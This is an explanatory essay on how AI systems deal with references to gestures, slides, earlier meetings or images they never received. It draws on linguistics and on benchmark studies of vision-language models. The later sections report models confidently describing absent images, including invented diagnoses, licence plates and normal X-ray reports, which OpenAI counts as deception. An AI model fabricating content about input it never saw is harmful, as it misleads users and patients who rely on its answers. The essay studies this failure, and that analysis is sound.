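# How AI systems should handle references to things they never saw or heard

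## What does it mean for a reference to depend on something the model never received?

In linguistics and the philosophy of language, reference is the relation between words and the particular things people use them to talk about. A referring expression is a word or phrase used to pick out a particular thing, person, place or event, such as "this one" or "the plan", and what it picks out is its referent. Many referring expressions can't be understood from the words alone, because the speaker is pointing at something or means something discussed the day before. AI systems that transcribe meetings, draft notes or answer questions often receive the words without this context, and then they can't determine from their input what the speaker was talking about.

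Take an assistant whose only input is the transcript of a project meeting. It has to write the action items, and one of them must come from this sentence:

> Move this one before that one, like we agreed on Tuesday.

The speaker gave the instruction while pointing at one item on a slide and then another, and referred to an agreement from a different meeting that the assistant has no record of. Everyone in the room knew what to do, but nobody could carry out the instruction from the transcript alone, even though it is accurate to the word.

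"This one", "that one", "we" and, less obviously, "Tuesday" are deictic expressions, meaning words whose referent depends on the situation in which someone says them. If the file gives the date of the meeting, "Tuesday" is presumably the last Tuesday before it. A list of attendees gives a fair idea of who "we" are, although the people who agreed on Tuesday may have been a different group. Neither the date nor the list helps with "this one", which relied on another channel (any route by which information reaches a participant, such as speech, sight, an attached file or an earlier conversation). The people in the meeting had sight and memory as well as speech, while the assistant had only the speech, in written form.

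Even the meaning of "move" is uncertain. In *Structure and Ostension in the Interpretation of Discourse Deixis*, the computational linguist Bonnie Webber distinguishes what a speaker points to from what the speaker refers to by pointing. Here the speaker points to a box on a slide but may be referring to the piece of work it represents, so "move" could mean editing the slide or changing the schedule.

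### Inside the text and outside it

Linguists call a reference endophoric when its referent is in the text, and exophoric when it is in the surroundings. Talmy makes much the same distinction in *Targeting in Language*, between referents that are elements of the current discourse and referents outside it in space and time. Willemsen and Skantze (2025), in *Detecting Referring Expressions in Visually Grounded Dialogue with Autoregressive Language Models*, give an exchange that contains both. One person asks whether the other has seen Schrödinger's cat, and the other replies, "Yeah, here it is." Anyone who has read the question can tell that "it" is the cat, but "here" is a spot in the room that the text doesn't identify.

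The form of a word like "that" does not show whether it refers to something inside or outside the text. In one of Webber's examples, John builds a two-armed robot and Mary teaches it to play the saxophone. If the next sentence is "That took her six months", "that" means the teaching. If it is "That earned them both As", it means the whole project. Both uses are endophoric, though neither has a single noun to match. So a system that reads "that" in a transcript has good reason to search there first, but it will nearly always find a possible referent, even when the word refers to something outside the transcript.

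Still, a system can often tell from the wording that a referent lies outside the text, even when it can't work out what the referent is. For example, "this one" followed by "that one", when no pair of things has been mentioned, suggests that somebody was pointing. Willemsen and Skantze trained a text-only language model to mark the phrases in a dialogue that refer to something visible, and found that the wording alone was often enough. They still regard even this task, which doesn't require identifying the referents, as inherently involving both sight and text.

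### What the people in the room share

The help that the words need comes from common ground: what the participants know, and know each other to know. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates the second half of that definition with two people, Ken and Maggy, who are to meet at the British Museum at noon. It is not enough that each happens to expect this. Each must also take it that they both do. In one formal version, which goes back to the philosopher David Lewis, a proposition *p* is common ground for a group if and only if there is some basis *b* such that:

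1. each member has information that *b* holds;
2. *b* indicates to each of them that they all have that information;
3. *b* indicates to each of them that *p*.

In the meeting, *p* is that the speaker means these two items, and *b* is everyone watching the speaker point at the slide. The assistant already fails the first condition because it received a sentence that depends on *b* but did not receive *b*.

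The encyclopedia also distinguishes communal common ground, which members of a culture or profession share, from personal common ground, which comes from experiences that particular people had together. It argues that chatbots have little of either, because they have no biography and the only community they share with people is that of English speakers. The claim about community seems too strong for current models, which can discuss leptons with a physicist without much trouble. But the action item depends on personal common ground, and a model can't learn what this team agreed on Tuesday by knowing more about the world.

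How much a speaker must assume about the hearer depends on the evidence they share. Clark and Marshall, in *Definite Reference and Mutual Knowledge* (1981), start with two people at a table who are looking at a candle and at each other. Either can say "this candle" assuming only that both are attending at the same time and that both are rational. If they looked at the candle earlier, the speaker must also assume that the hearer can recall it. If it is in view but the hearer has not yet noticed it, the hearer must be able to locate it. If something came up only in talk, the hearer must also have understood the earlier mention. Clark and Marshall match pointing words to evidence from a shared scene, pronouns like "it" to evidence from earlier talk, and proper names to evidence from membership of a community.

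When people share a view, they have the strongest evidence of what is meant, so they can use the shortest phrases. The better they can see what is meant, the less of it they put into words, which makes things difficult for anyone working from a transcript.

The sources that go missing are mostly of these kinds:

- Gesture and gaze: a pointing finger, a nod towards a door, or a glance that shows who "you" is.
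- The shared scene or screen: a slide, a whiteboard, the part on the workbench, the web page that both people have open.
- An earlier conversation: Tuesday's meeting, a phone call, or a previous chat with the same assistant that it no longer has.
- An attachment: the file in "see attached" that never arrived or that the software could not open.
- An external workspace: the calendar, ticket tracker, shared folder or code repository in which "the open ticket" is obvious to the team.

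The meeting sentence depends on the first three at once.

### How "this" gets its referent

In *Demonstratives*, the philosopher David Kaplan (1977) explains why the rules of a language don't always determine what a word refers to. They are enough for "I" or "tomorrow", given who is speaking and when. Even someone who says "I" while pointing at a neighbour still refers to themselves. But when people use "that" or "he" to pick out something around them, the word also needs a demonstration, typically a pointing gesture at something in view. Kaplan calls a demonstrative without a demonstration *incomplete*.

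A demonstrative is *vacuous*, rather than incomplete, when the speaker supplies a demonstration but it fails. There may be nothing there, because the speaker is hallucinating. It may be the wrong kind of thing, as when someone points at a flower and says "he", believing it to be a man in disguise. Or there may be too many things, as when someone says "that vine" and points at two intertwined vines. In the meeting, the demonstration worked, and the sentence was complete when the speaker said it. It became incomplete when the transcript left out the demonstration.

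Kaplan later came to think that the speaker's "directing intention" determines the referent and that the gesture merely makes the intention visible, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indexicals* entry. In a passage that Robert Seltzer quotes, Kaplan calls the gesture "an aid to communication, like speaking more slowly and loudly".

Philosophers disagree about what determines the referent of a phrase like "that F". Colin McGinn proposed that it is the first F along the line from the speaker's pointing finger. Howard Wettstein holds that it depends on the cues a competent, attentive addressee would reasonably take the speaker to be using. Jeffrey King requires both that the speaker intends the object and that an attentive hearer would recognise the intention. Others say the referent is whatever is most salient at the time. Each view has problems. Gestures are often vague,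 and speakers can have conflicting intentions. If intention alone were enough, people could use any word to refer to anything they liked.

A system that has only the transcript faces the same problem whichever of these views is right, because on each view, what determines the reference lies outside what the system received. This is true even of conventionalism, the view that demonstratives need nothing beyond language. Conventionalists count the pointing gesture as a linguistic item, so on their view the transcript is missing part of the sentence.

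The dispute matters when somebody tries to recover the referent. Suppose the speaker meant the third item on the slide but accidentally pointed to the fourth. The referent is the fourth item under McGinn's rule, but the third if the speaker's directing intention determines it. A video would support the fourth, and only the speaker could correct that reading. For writing an action item, the intention seems the better target because the team wants the work the speaker had in mind. A recording of the gesture is therefore good but not conclusive evidence.

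### Three cases that look alike

"It isn't clear what this refers to" can describe at least two different problems, and a third often gets mixed up with them.

One is ambiguity. Suppose the transcript reads, "We still have the pilot and the security review. Move it before the launch." There are two candidates for "it", both in the input, and the task is to choose. (Philosophers often keep the word "ambiguity" for expressions like "bank", which have a fixed, limited number of meanings. Here it means two or more candidate referents within the input.)

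Another case is a missing fact about something the assistant can identify. "Move the security review before the launch" makes clear what to move, but if the action item also needs a due date and nobody mentioned one, the assistant can write everything except the date.

The meeting sentence has a missing referent. The people involved knew what the sentence referred to, but the information that identified it was in a channel the system did not receive. The system therefore has no candidates to choose between, and no known thing to which a missing detail could belong.

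How a reference is classified depends on the input as well as the sentence. If the assistant receives the slide but not the gesture, and the slide has nine items, the problem changes from a missing referent to an ambiguity among nine candidates.

Systems go wrong when they treat a missing referent as an ambiguity. Suppose a transcript mentions three pieces of work, and a system gives them probabilities of 70, 20 and 10 percent of being what "this one" refers to. Those figures add up to 100 only because the system has assumed that the answer is among the three. If there is only a 10 percent chance of that, the top candidate's probability is really 7 percent, and there is a 90 percent chance that "this one" refers to something nobody named. Reading the transcript more closely will only shift probability among the three. Asking "Did you mean the pilot or the security review?" relies on the same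 assumption, and the answer may well be neither.

In *Scorekeeping in a Language Game*, Lewis (1979) holds that "the cat" refers to the most salient cat, and that things can become salient for reasons unrelated to the conversation. In his example, a cat called Bruce is dashing madly about the room. Lewis says that the cat is in the carton, and that it will never meet "our other cat", which lives in New Zealand. To anyone in the room, "the cat" is Bruce, but Lewis never names or describes Bruce in those remarks, and all the detail in them is about the other cat. A program that ranked the cats by how much of the text is about each would wrongly conclude that the New Zealand cat is in the carton.

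Tests of language models can have the same assumption built in. *PUB* (Sravanthi, Doshi and colleagues, 2024), an early benchmark of how well models interpret language in context, included 2,000 questions about conversations with deictic expressions. The only possible answers were "Yes" and "No", so a model could get full marks without having to notice that a referent was absent.

### Why "the plan" raises no alarm

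"This one" looks odd on the page, but phrases such as "the plan" don't, and Lewis offers an explanation. Some sentences are acceptable only if the participants already take something for granted. "All Fred's children are asleep", for example, requires that Fred has children. If nobody has mentioned any children, the hearers usually just start to take it for granted, without comment, that he has some. Lewis writes that "straightway that presupposition springs into existence", provided that nobody objects, and calls this accommodation.

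Lewis contrasts conversation with baseball. If a batter walks to first base after three balls, when the rules require four, the count is still three. In conversation, the context tends to adjust so that what people say counts as acceptable. Definite phrases often rely on this. In Webber's example, a narrator walks up to a house and notices that "the side door" is wide open. Not all houses have side doors, but readers assume that this one does.

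Accommodation supplies the existence of the thing and very little else. That is enough for the reader of Webber's story, who doesn't need to know what the door looks like. With "like we agreed on Tuesday", the people who were there on Tuesday have nothing to accommodate, because they remember the agreement. The assistant can reasonably accept that there was an agreement, but it still doesn't know what was agreed, and an action item needs that content. Even accepting that there was an agreement carries some risk, because speakers misremember and the assistant can't tell an agreement it never heard from one that never happened. It reads the transcript afterwards, so it can't object as the people in the room could have.

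### The possible responses

A system that meets a missing referent can do one of six things, and some of them combine.

- A silent guess: the system picks a referent and writes as if it were certain. When the thing missing is an image, the result is a mirage, an answer that describes a picture the model never received.
- A stated assumption: the system acts on a guess about the referent and tells the user what the guess was.
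- A clarification question: the system asks what the speaker meant, which requires somebody who is there to answer and who knows.
- A look-up: the system goes to the missing channel itself, for instance by opening the slides or searching for notes from Tuesday.
- Declining: the system does not carry out the task, or leaves out the part that depends on the referent.
- A gap mark: the system completes what it can and puts a visible note in the output that it could not determine the referent, with the reason if it knows it.

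## What do people do when they cannot tell what is meant?

People who can't tell what a speaker means can guess, ask or look, much as an AI system can, but they usually have the speaker there to help. In *Grounding in Communication*, the psychologists Clark and Brennan (1991) describe understanding as something speaker and listener work out together, through a process they call grounding. The speaker presents some words, and the listener gives evidence of having understood them. They can move on once both believe the listener has understood well enough for the purpose at hand. Friends gossiping can let an unclear "he" go by, but callers to British directory enquiries repeated back the telephone numbers they were given more than 70 percent of the time.

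Speakers want positive evidence that they have been understood, and don't take silence as enough. Listeners provide it by saying "uh huh", by visibly paying attention, or by carrying on with a suitable next step, such as answering the question. From a person, a suitable next step is very good evidence, because it's hard to answer a question properly without understanding it. It is much weaker evidence from a language model, which can produce a plausible reply to almost anything. If the assistant writes a confident action item about the pilot, the team will assume that it knew which item the speaker meant.

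When it matters which thing or person the speaker means, people check in several ways. A listener can point and ask "You mean this one?", or offer another description of the same person. A speaker can name a part, wait for an "okay", and only then explain what to do with it. These checks all require a partner who can respond.

### What the medium costs

Clark and Brennan argue that people try to minimise the total effort for both of them, and that the medium determines which ways of checking are cheap. They list eight features that a medium may have:

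- The two people share the same surroundings.
- They can see each other.
- They can hear each other.
- A message arrives at about the time the sender produces it.
- Both can send at once.
- Their turns stay in order.
- The receiver can go back over a message.
- The sender can revise a message before the other person gets it.

Face-to-face conversation has all of these features except the last two. People on the telephone also lack shared surroundings and can't see each other, so they have to describe things instead of pointing. Letters and email can be reread and revised, but have none of the other six features.

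People change how they give instructions when taking turns requires more effort. Clark and Brennan discuss a study by Cohen in which tutors explained how to assemble a pump. Over the telephone, a tutor would first get the student to find the little blue cap, and give the instruction only after hearing "yep". Tutors who typed put the description and the instruction into one message, because each change of turn took more effort.

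An assistant that reads a transcript after the meeting can reread the words, but has none of the other seven features. This would matter less if somebody had written the words for it. A letter writer names the item on a slide because the reader can't see it, but the speaker in the meeting was talking to people who could.

Clark and Krych (2004), in *Speaking while monitoring addressees for understanding*, measured how much a shared view helps. A director told a builder how to assemble ten small Lego models, each copied from a prototype that only the director could see. Pairs averaged 90 seconds per model when the director could see the builder's blocks and 194 seconds when a barrier hid them. On the one model that Clark and Krych timed in detail, checking took 5 percent of the time with a view of the blocks and 21 percent without. Being able to see each other's faces made no measurable difference.

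The speakers also used expressions such as "this", "there" and "like that" less often when the director couldn't see the blocks (11 percent of turns) than when both could (31 percent). Without that shared view, they mostly used "this" and "that" for blocks they had just mentioned, a kind of reference that a transcript preserves.

Neither group made many mistakes. But when ten other directors recorded their instructions, the ten builders who worked from the tapes got 39 percent of the models wrong, even though they paused or rewound nearly eight times per model. The pairs who could talk but had the barrier between them got 5 percent wrong. When Clark and Krych gave the worst director's tape to a second builder, that builder got nine of the ten models wrong, so the instructions were probably at fault. These directors knew they were speaking to someone who wasn't there, whereas people in a meeting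 often aren't thinking about the transcript at all.

### How often people ask

Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*, studied 48.5 hours of informal conversation in 12 languages, one of them a sign language. They counted 2,053 cases in which a listener signalled a problem for the speaker to fix, or about one every 1.4 minutes. In every language, listeners mostly used the same three forms:

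- "Huh?", which leaves open what the problem is.
- "Who?", which asks about one part of what the speaker said.
- "She had a boy?", which offers a guess for the speaker to confirm.

Listeners tended to ask the most specific question they could, although "huh?" would have taken less effort. The question and the clarification together were on average about as long as the remark that caused the trouble, so asking took little time.

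People often cannot tell what is meant because they misheard the words. Purver, Ginzburg and Healey, in *On the Means for Clarification in Dialogue*, examined about 150,000 words of transcribed English dialogue. Clarification questions made up just under 4 percent of sentences in everyday talk, and just under 3 percent when settings such as lessons and business meetings were included. About 35 percent of the questions were about which words the speaker had used, while only 14.5 percent were classed as questions about what or whom a word refers to.

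That 14.5 percent is probably too low as an estimate of trouble with referents, though. In one of the examples, Sarah tells Leon that "she's taken", Leon asks "Who?", and Sarah replies that she means Cath Long. Leon's question is about a referent, but Purver and colleagues put short questions of this form in other categories.

People seem to ask somewhat more often when they have a job to do together. *Form, Intonation and Function of Clarification Requests in German task-oriented spoken dialogues* (Rodríguez and Schlangen, 2004) reports 230 clarification questions in 3,962 turns of dialogue in which one person told another how to build a model plane. *Implications for Generating Clarification Requests in Task-oriented Dialogues* (Rieser and Moore, 2005) compares these questions with 98 from telephone calls to a travel agent.

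| | Telephone, booking travel | Shared view, building a plane |
|---|---|---|
| Share of turns with a clarification question | 4.6% | 5.8% |
| Questions about a hearing problem | 30.6% | 11.7% |
| Questions about a noun phrase ("Which square?") | 39.8% | 24.4% |
| Questions about a deictic expression ("Where is 'there'?") | one question | 27.4% |
| Questions about the speaker's intention | 8.2% | 22.2% |

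Over the telephone, hardly anyone had to ask what "this" or "there" meant. The Lego results suggest that this is because people use such words less when they know they don't share a view. The plane builders shared a view, but "there" was still sometimes unclear.

Nearly three quarters of the telephone questions were requests to confirm a guess. When a customer wanted to return on "Thursday the fifth", for example, the agent asked, "The fifth of February?" In both sets of dialogues, more than nine in ten questions were about the previous turn. People ask while the speaker still remembers what they meant, and an assistant that gets the transcript an hour later is too late to do so.

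Listeners also have to notice that something is missing. In a voice-only task described in *Speaking through a noisy channel*, Schlangen and Fernández replaced about 10 percent of the speaker's signal with noise, and listeners asked more of the questions people use when they haven't heard something. A burst of noise is easy to notice, but a transcript that leaves out a gesture has no visible gap where the gesture was.

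### People and models in Minecraft

In *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025) examined whether unclear references make people ask for clarification. They used 100 dialogues from a building task in Minecraft, in which an "architect", who can see the target structure but can't touch the blocks, tells a "builder" what to do. They merged two existing sets of annotations, one of what each phrase refers to and one of how each utterance relates to earlier ones. They counted a phrase as ambiguous if the annotators had given it two or more possible referents.

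The dialogues contained 182 clarification questions and 218 confirmation questions. Madge and colleagues report these as 3.1 and 3.7 percent of utterances, but the paper lists 3,343 utterances for the corpus, which would make them 5.4 and 6.5 percent, so the counts are safer to use than the percentages. The dialogues also contained 24 ambiguous references to something in the conversation and 16 to something in the game world. Madge and colleagues found only one case in which an ambiguous reference to the conversation was even near the subject of a later clarification question.

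Much of the ambiguity was harmless. When an architect says "that's perfect", nobody needs to know exactly what "that" covers. Builders asked about the task instead, with questions like "what color blocks?" But some guesses were wrong. When one architect mentioned "the previous one", the builder went ahead without asking which one that was, and had to redo the work after the architect replied, "not the one you just placed".

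Madge and colleagues then gave language models the same conversations up to the relevant point. When the architect referred to "the previous one", one model asked which of two places the architect meant. Llama 3.3 70B did best on ambiguous references to the game world, asking five relevant questions where the human builders had asked none. Llama 2 13B also asked none, but it asked three when the prompt included a worked example of step-by-step reasoning.

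The paper concludes that models ask more than people about references and less about the task. The claim about references rests on very small numbers, and the prompt told the builder models that they "MUST include a question" if an instruction might be unclear. That result is therefore weak evidence of what models do without being told to ask. The paper supports the claim about the task with examples but no separate count. The models never built something and then asked "like that?", as people often did. But in the examples where a human builder asked about colour or orientation, a model asked much the same thing. All of the models are small or old by now, so I don't expect the numbers to carry over to current ones.

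Over half of the questions in the plane-building dialogues were about references. This is compatible with the Minecraft result, because people can ask about references fairly often and still not ask about most of the ambiguous ones. Rodríguez and Schlangen started from the questions and looked for their causes, while Madge and colleagues started from ambiguous phrases and looked for questions nearby.

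### Why it can make sense to act first

The human builders' guessing is often efficient, though it looks careless. The architect watches the structure change and objects if a block goes in the wrong place. The builder can therefore check a guess by placing the block instead of asking a question. The Lego builders often held a block just above the spot where they thought it should go and waited for the director to react. Holding a block this way made up about 40 percent of the builders' actions that Clark and Krych analysed.

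Suppose that a builder guesses right four times out of five, that a question takes 6 seconds, and that a misplaced block takes 10 seconds to fix. Asking takes 6 seconds every time, while guessing adds an average of 2 seconds for fixing mistakes. This comparison holds only if somebody notices every misplaced block. If nobody does, the harm from a wrong guess depends on what follows from building the wrong thing.

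The assistant with the meeting transcript can't rely on anyone to notice a mistake. It can't check its action item against the slide or see how anyone reacts. The speaker may check the list, but the person who acts on it could be a colleague who missed the meeting. To that colleague, "Move the pilot before the security review" would look reasonable even if the speaker meant something else.

### Writing for readers who were not there

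Readers of court transcripts have the same problem, because they can't see what a witness pointed at. The best remedy is for somebody in the room to describe the gesture while everyone can still see it. AAERT's *Nonverbal Communication in Legal Transcripts*, guidance from a US association of electronic court reporters and transcribers, gives the example "Let the record show the witness has indicated the red vehicle on the left". Once a lawyer has said this, the transcript identifies the vehicle, and anyone who saw the witness point elsewhere can object. Some doctors now describe gestures aloud in a similar way for software that records their consultations.

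If nobody describes the gesture, the reporter can add a note. AAERT's samples vary in how much they preserve:

- "The pain started here. (Points to left shoulder)" supplies the referent.
- "I was approaching this intersection (indicating)" shows that the witness made a gesture, but not which intersection it was.
- "(No audible response)" shows that the witness gave no spoken answer, and leaves open whether there was a nod.

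Court reporters don't agree that they should describe gestures at all. *Reporter's description on the record of nonverbal communications, events or gestures*, an ethics opinion from the National Court Reporters Association, another US body, treats such descriptions as a violation of the association's code in the situations it covers. To describe a nod, for example, the reporter has to interpret whether it meant yes or no, as Veritext's *What To Do If*, a column from a court-reporting firm, points out. A reporter who writes "(Nods affirmatively)" has in effect supplied the witness's answer.

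Marking an omission is less contentious, because it requires no interpretation. The Arizona Courts' rules require a note in parentheses, such as "(JURY SELECTION NOT TRANSCRIBED)", when a transcript leaves out part of a hearing.

Commercial transcribers have rules about when to add a tag to a transcript. DBF's *Non-Speech Notation*, a guide for transcribers, tells them to tag a nod or a shake of the head only when it replaces a spoken answer. They should leave tags out if the speech already makes everything clear. When people talk over each other, transcribers use the "crosstalk" tag only if part of the interruption is inaudible in the recording. They tag background noise only if a speaker mentions it.

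Parrot's *Non-Speech Notation*, a closely related guide, lets transcribers make a tag more specific where necessary, as in "pointing-at-photograph". But they may tag a gesture only if they have video. A transcriber with only a sound recording therefore types "this one" and leaves no sign that anybody pointed.

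## Do models notice when the image they are asked about is missing?

Vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text, often describe an image they never received. The image may be missing because an upload failed, the user forgot the attachment, or one program dropped the file while passing the question to another. A missing image ought to be easier to notice than a missing gesture, because a message asking what is wrong in "this X-ray" either contains an image or doesn't.

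### Phantom-0

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) introduced the name "mirage" for these answers. Its test, Phantom-0, was published in March 2026 and has 200 questions about images, with no images attached. There are ten questions in each of 20 categories, including chest X-rays, licence plates, circuit diagrams, satellite views and paintings. The researchers sent each question as plain text with no other instructions. The models tested included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, all released in 2025.

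On average, the models confidently described the missing images more than 60 percent of the time. Gemini 3 Pro gave the number of a Texas licence plate and an exact count of 98 people in a crowd. When the researchers asked what tissue was on a slide, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle, and both cited textbook features of the tissue they named as evidence.

GPT-5 also graded the answers. An answer counted as a mirage if it neither mentioned a missing image nor expressed uncertainty. The measure is slightly rough, because an answer that described a picture at length but hedged about some detail could go uncounted.

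The questions take the image for granted, which makes the test realistic, because people whose upload has failed believe the image is there and will word their questions the same way. For example, "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" presupposes both an X-ray and a fracture. One objection to this wording is that hearers usually let such presuppositions pass, as Lewis observed.

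The mirage rate rose when Asadi and colleagues added an instruction of a kind that is common in evaluations: "Base your statements on the visual evidence in the data." Most of the models then produced mirages 90 to 100 percent of the time, even though one might expect the instruction to make a model look for the evidence and find none. Such instructions can improve accuracy when there is an image.

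### Diagnoses from nothing

In another experiment, the researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of medical image that they had not attached: a skin mole, an electrocardiogram, a brain MRI, a chest X-ray and a pathology slide. They repeated each request 200 times with different random seeds.

"Normal" and "no diagnosis" were among the most common results. "No diagnosis" covered empty answers, refusals and answers that pointed out the missing image. But diseases together outnumbered these results, and the most frequent diseases included melanoma, carcinoma and a type of heart attack that needs emergency treatment.

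These requests began with the false statement "number of image attachments: 1", which Asadi and colleagues added to imitate the information that software passes to a model along with a picture. The results are therefore closer to what might happen if an upload failed after the software had counted the attachment. They don't show how often Gemini 3 Pro would diagnose a disease if somebody forgot to attach an image. Asking for a "final diagnosis" may also have made the model more likely to name a disease than a neutral question would have.

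An invented normal result can do harm too. When asked about a missing chest X-ray in Phantom-0, GPT-5 wrote a structured report describing clear lungs and no acute abnormality. A patient who received that report might see no reason to send the X-ray again.

### Correct answers without the picture

Mirages are harder to catch because they are often correct. Asadi and colleagues gave four models the questions from six benchmarks meant to test image or video understanding, but left out the images and videos. On average, the models kept 70 to 80 percent of the accuracy they had when the images and videos were included.

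On MicroVQA, a benchmark about microscope images, GPT-5.1 answered 61.5 percent of the questions correctly with the images and 44 percent without them. Picking at random from the five options would give 20 percent, so part of the score without images is luck. The text of the questions raised its accuracy 24 points above chance, and the images added another 17.5.

The researchers also trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat the average radiologist by more than 10 percent, and some of its explanations were indistinguishable from the reference ones. So neither a correct answer nor a convincing explanation is good evidence that a model received the image.

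To get a fairer test of vision, Asadi and colleagues removed every question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without the image. This left only 23 to 26 percent of the questions in the three benchmarks they filtered. These figures exaggerate the benchmarks' flaws, because the procedure also removes questions that models guessed correctly by chance. If three models each picked one of five options at random, at least one would be right on about 49 percent of the questions, so the procedure would remove nearly half of even a perfect benchmark.

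### What happens when the model is told

Another experiment compared two ways of asking GPT-5.1 the same questions without their images. In one, the researchers left out the image without saying so. In the other, they told the model that "the image has been removed for this question" and asked it to take its best guess and give its reason.

GPT-5.1's accuracy fell on all three benchmarks when it was told that the image was missing. On one of them, MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, it did better without the warning in 23 subjects, worse in five and equally well in two.

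If GPT-5.1 had already been treating the image as missing and guessing, the warning should have made little difference. Asadi and colleagues infer that the model relies cautiously on the question when it is told to guess, but otherwise behaves as if it had an image and picks up on further patterns in the text. They acknowledge that they haven't observed the mechanism directly.

The experiment shows that an explicit warning changes how the model answers, but not that the model fails to detect the missing image without one. The instructions in both conditions required it to choose exactly one option, so it might have detected the absence and still chosen an option without mentioning it. The warning also combined a statement that the image was missing with requests for a guess and a reason, and any of these could have lowered the score. Stating that the image was missing without requesting a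 guess would have been a cleaner test.

### Some models do object

Counting how often models refuse to answer gives better evidence of whether they can notice that an image is missing. *OneScene-Bench* (Suhas, Das and colleagues, October 2026) tests models with questions about two photographs of the same scene. As a check, the researchers removed the photographs and put the questions to four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They counted a response as a refusal only if the model explicitly said it couldn't answer without the images.

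| Question | Required answer | Refusals by Gemma-4-31B | Refusals by each of the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two objects is closer to a third? | "Answer: A" or "Answer: C" | 293 of 300 | 0 |
| Do the two views contradict each other? | "Answer: YES" or "Answer: NO" | 300 of 300 | 0 |
| How many of these objects are in the scene? | One integer, no explanation | 21 of 700 | 0 |

The other three were Qwen3-VL-32B, InternVL3.5-38B and LLaVA-OneVision-2-8B. Between them, they answered 3,900 questions about photographs they didn't have without a single explicit refusal.

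Gemma's results are more informative because they differ so much between tasks. The images were missing in all three, and Gemma can evidently detect that, yet it gave a number for nearly every counting question. About a quarter of the numbers were right. So a model that answers without objecting may still be able to detect that the image is missing. Suhas and colleagues didn't test why counting was different. The ban on explanations may have contributed, or perhaps a small number seems like a safe guess.

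Accuracy scores alone would make Gemma, the only model that behaved sensibly, look like the worst of the four. Without images, it scored 1.7 percent on the questions about which object is closer, while the other three scored between 54.7 and 63.7 percent, a little above the 50 percent expected from guessing.

Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues found a similar split in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (June 2026). They asked models yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, 1,852 of them about whether a finding such as pneumonia was present. With no image, Gemma-4-26B, a smaller relative of the model above, declined all 1,852. With the X-rays in place, it declined only 53 of the full set of 2,548 questions, a false abstention rate (declining although the needed input was present) of about 2 percent, so caution alone doesn't explain why it declined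 when the images were missing.

The other models kept answering. Without the X-ray, MedGemma-1.5-4B still gave 42.4 percent of the answers it had got right when shown the image, Qwen3-VL-32B 64.3 percent, and Mistral-Small-4 86.0 percent. These percentages need careful interpretation, because a model can keep many correct answers by always answering "No". Mistral-Small-4 answered "Yes" only 1.6 percent of the time without an image, and not much more often with one.

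The researchers also tried replacing every X-ray with the same photograph of a cat. Gemma declined 1,599 of the 1,852 questions, in most cases pointing out that the image showed no chest. When they used random visual noise instead, it declined only 840. Qwen3-VL-32B and MedGemma-1.5-4B answered "No" whenever they answered. Although a photograph of a cat shows no pneumonia, a doctor would take "No" as a statement about the patient.

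Lotfinia and colleagues gave one of their comparison systems, MedGemma-27B-text, only the questions. It declined to answer 251 of 696 questions about whether a sentence from a report matched the X-ray, and its replies requested the image. But it answered every question about whether a finding was present, nearly always with "Yes". As with Gemma's counting, whether the model declined to answer depended on the kind of question.

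### When the format demands an answer

All of these tests except Phantom-0 and the diagnosis experiment required a short answer in a fixed form. A model told to reply with one integer can't both obey and explain that there is no image, so the tests may partly measure how well models follow format instructions.

The best published evidence comes from OpenAI, which removed the charts from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts in scientific papers, and measured how often its models answered anyway. In August 2025, OpenAI reported that o3 gave confident answers about the missing charts 86.7 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for GPT-5. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on requests with important content removed, according to the model's system card, the safety report that accompanies a release.

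OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025) separates questions with strict output requirements from those with lenient ones. All the GPT models in this table are the "thinking" versions, which reason before they answer.

| Model | Reported | Answered without the chart, strict format | Answered without the chart, lenient format |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | August 2025 | 86.7% (formats not separated) | |
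| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 9% (formats not separated) | |
| GPT-5.1 | December 2025 | 34.3% | 34.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 88.8% | 54% |

For GPT-5.2, the objection is partly right. Its rate was 35 points lower when the format was lenient, and OpenAI explains that the model prioritized following the instruction over declining to answer. But it still answered more than half of the questions with the lenient format, and the format made no real difference to GPT-5.1. It is less clear whether GPT-5.1 was worse than GPT-5, because the August figure doesn't separate the formats and the two sets of questions may not have been the same.

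OpenAI lists these figures as "deception" rates. That may be too strong a word, since an attempted answer doesn't show that the model knew the chart was missing. The figures rose from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, while the deception rate OpenAI found in a large sample of ordinary ChatGPT traffic fell from 7.7 percent to 1.6 percent. A model can therefore get worse at pointing out a missing image even as it becomes more honest overall.

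Requiring a fixed answer format doesn't always stop models from mentioning that an image is missing. Gemma broke the required format in 593 of its 600 answers to the first two kinds of question in OneScene-Bench. In *Learning to See Before Seeing*, Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) put two multiple-choice questions to several models without the images in October 2025, and most of the models picked an option. Claude Sonnet 4 asked for the image both times. Claude Opus 4.1, a larger model from the same company, chose "the street" for one question and described its buildings and trees. But two models said they had no image and then gave an answer they clearly labelled as a guess. Two questions are far too few to estimate a rate, but they show that a model can choose an option and still mention the missing image.

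Newer models won't necessarily do better. Asadi and colleagues found that newer versions of a model sometimes had higher mirage rates than older ones. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) reports that the model sought much less context than GPT-5.2 in conversations about health, and that this was a weakness when information might be missing. Those conversations didn't test missing images, though. Suhas and colleagues tested two commercial models from 2026, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, but report refusals without images only for the four open-weight models they tested. The figures for GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and the other models from 2025 may not apply to the commercial models people use now.

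### Bare models and finished products

Asadi and colleagues measured their rates through the API, which developers use to send requests to a model from their own software, but most people use a chat app. A chat app usually adds its own instructions, and some of these may cover failed uploads. The researchers noticed that the chat versions acknowledged a missing image more often, but they give no rate.

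The chat versions lost this protection when the researchers added the false line "Number of attachments: 1" to their questions, and they produced mirages about as often as the models did through the API. The same could happen in an app that adds such a line automatically, if an upload fails and the app still adds the line.

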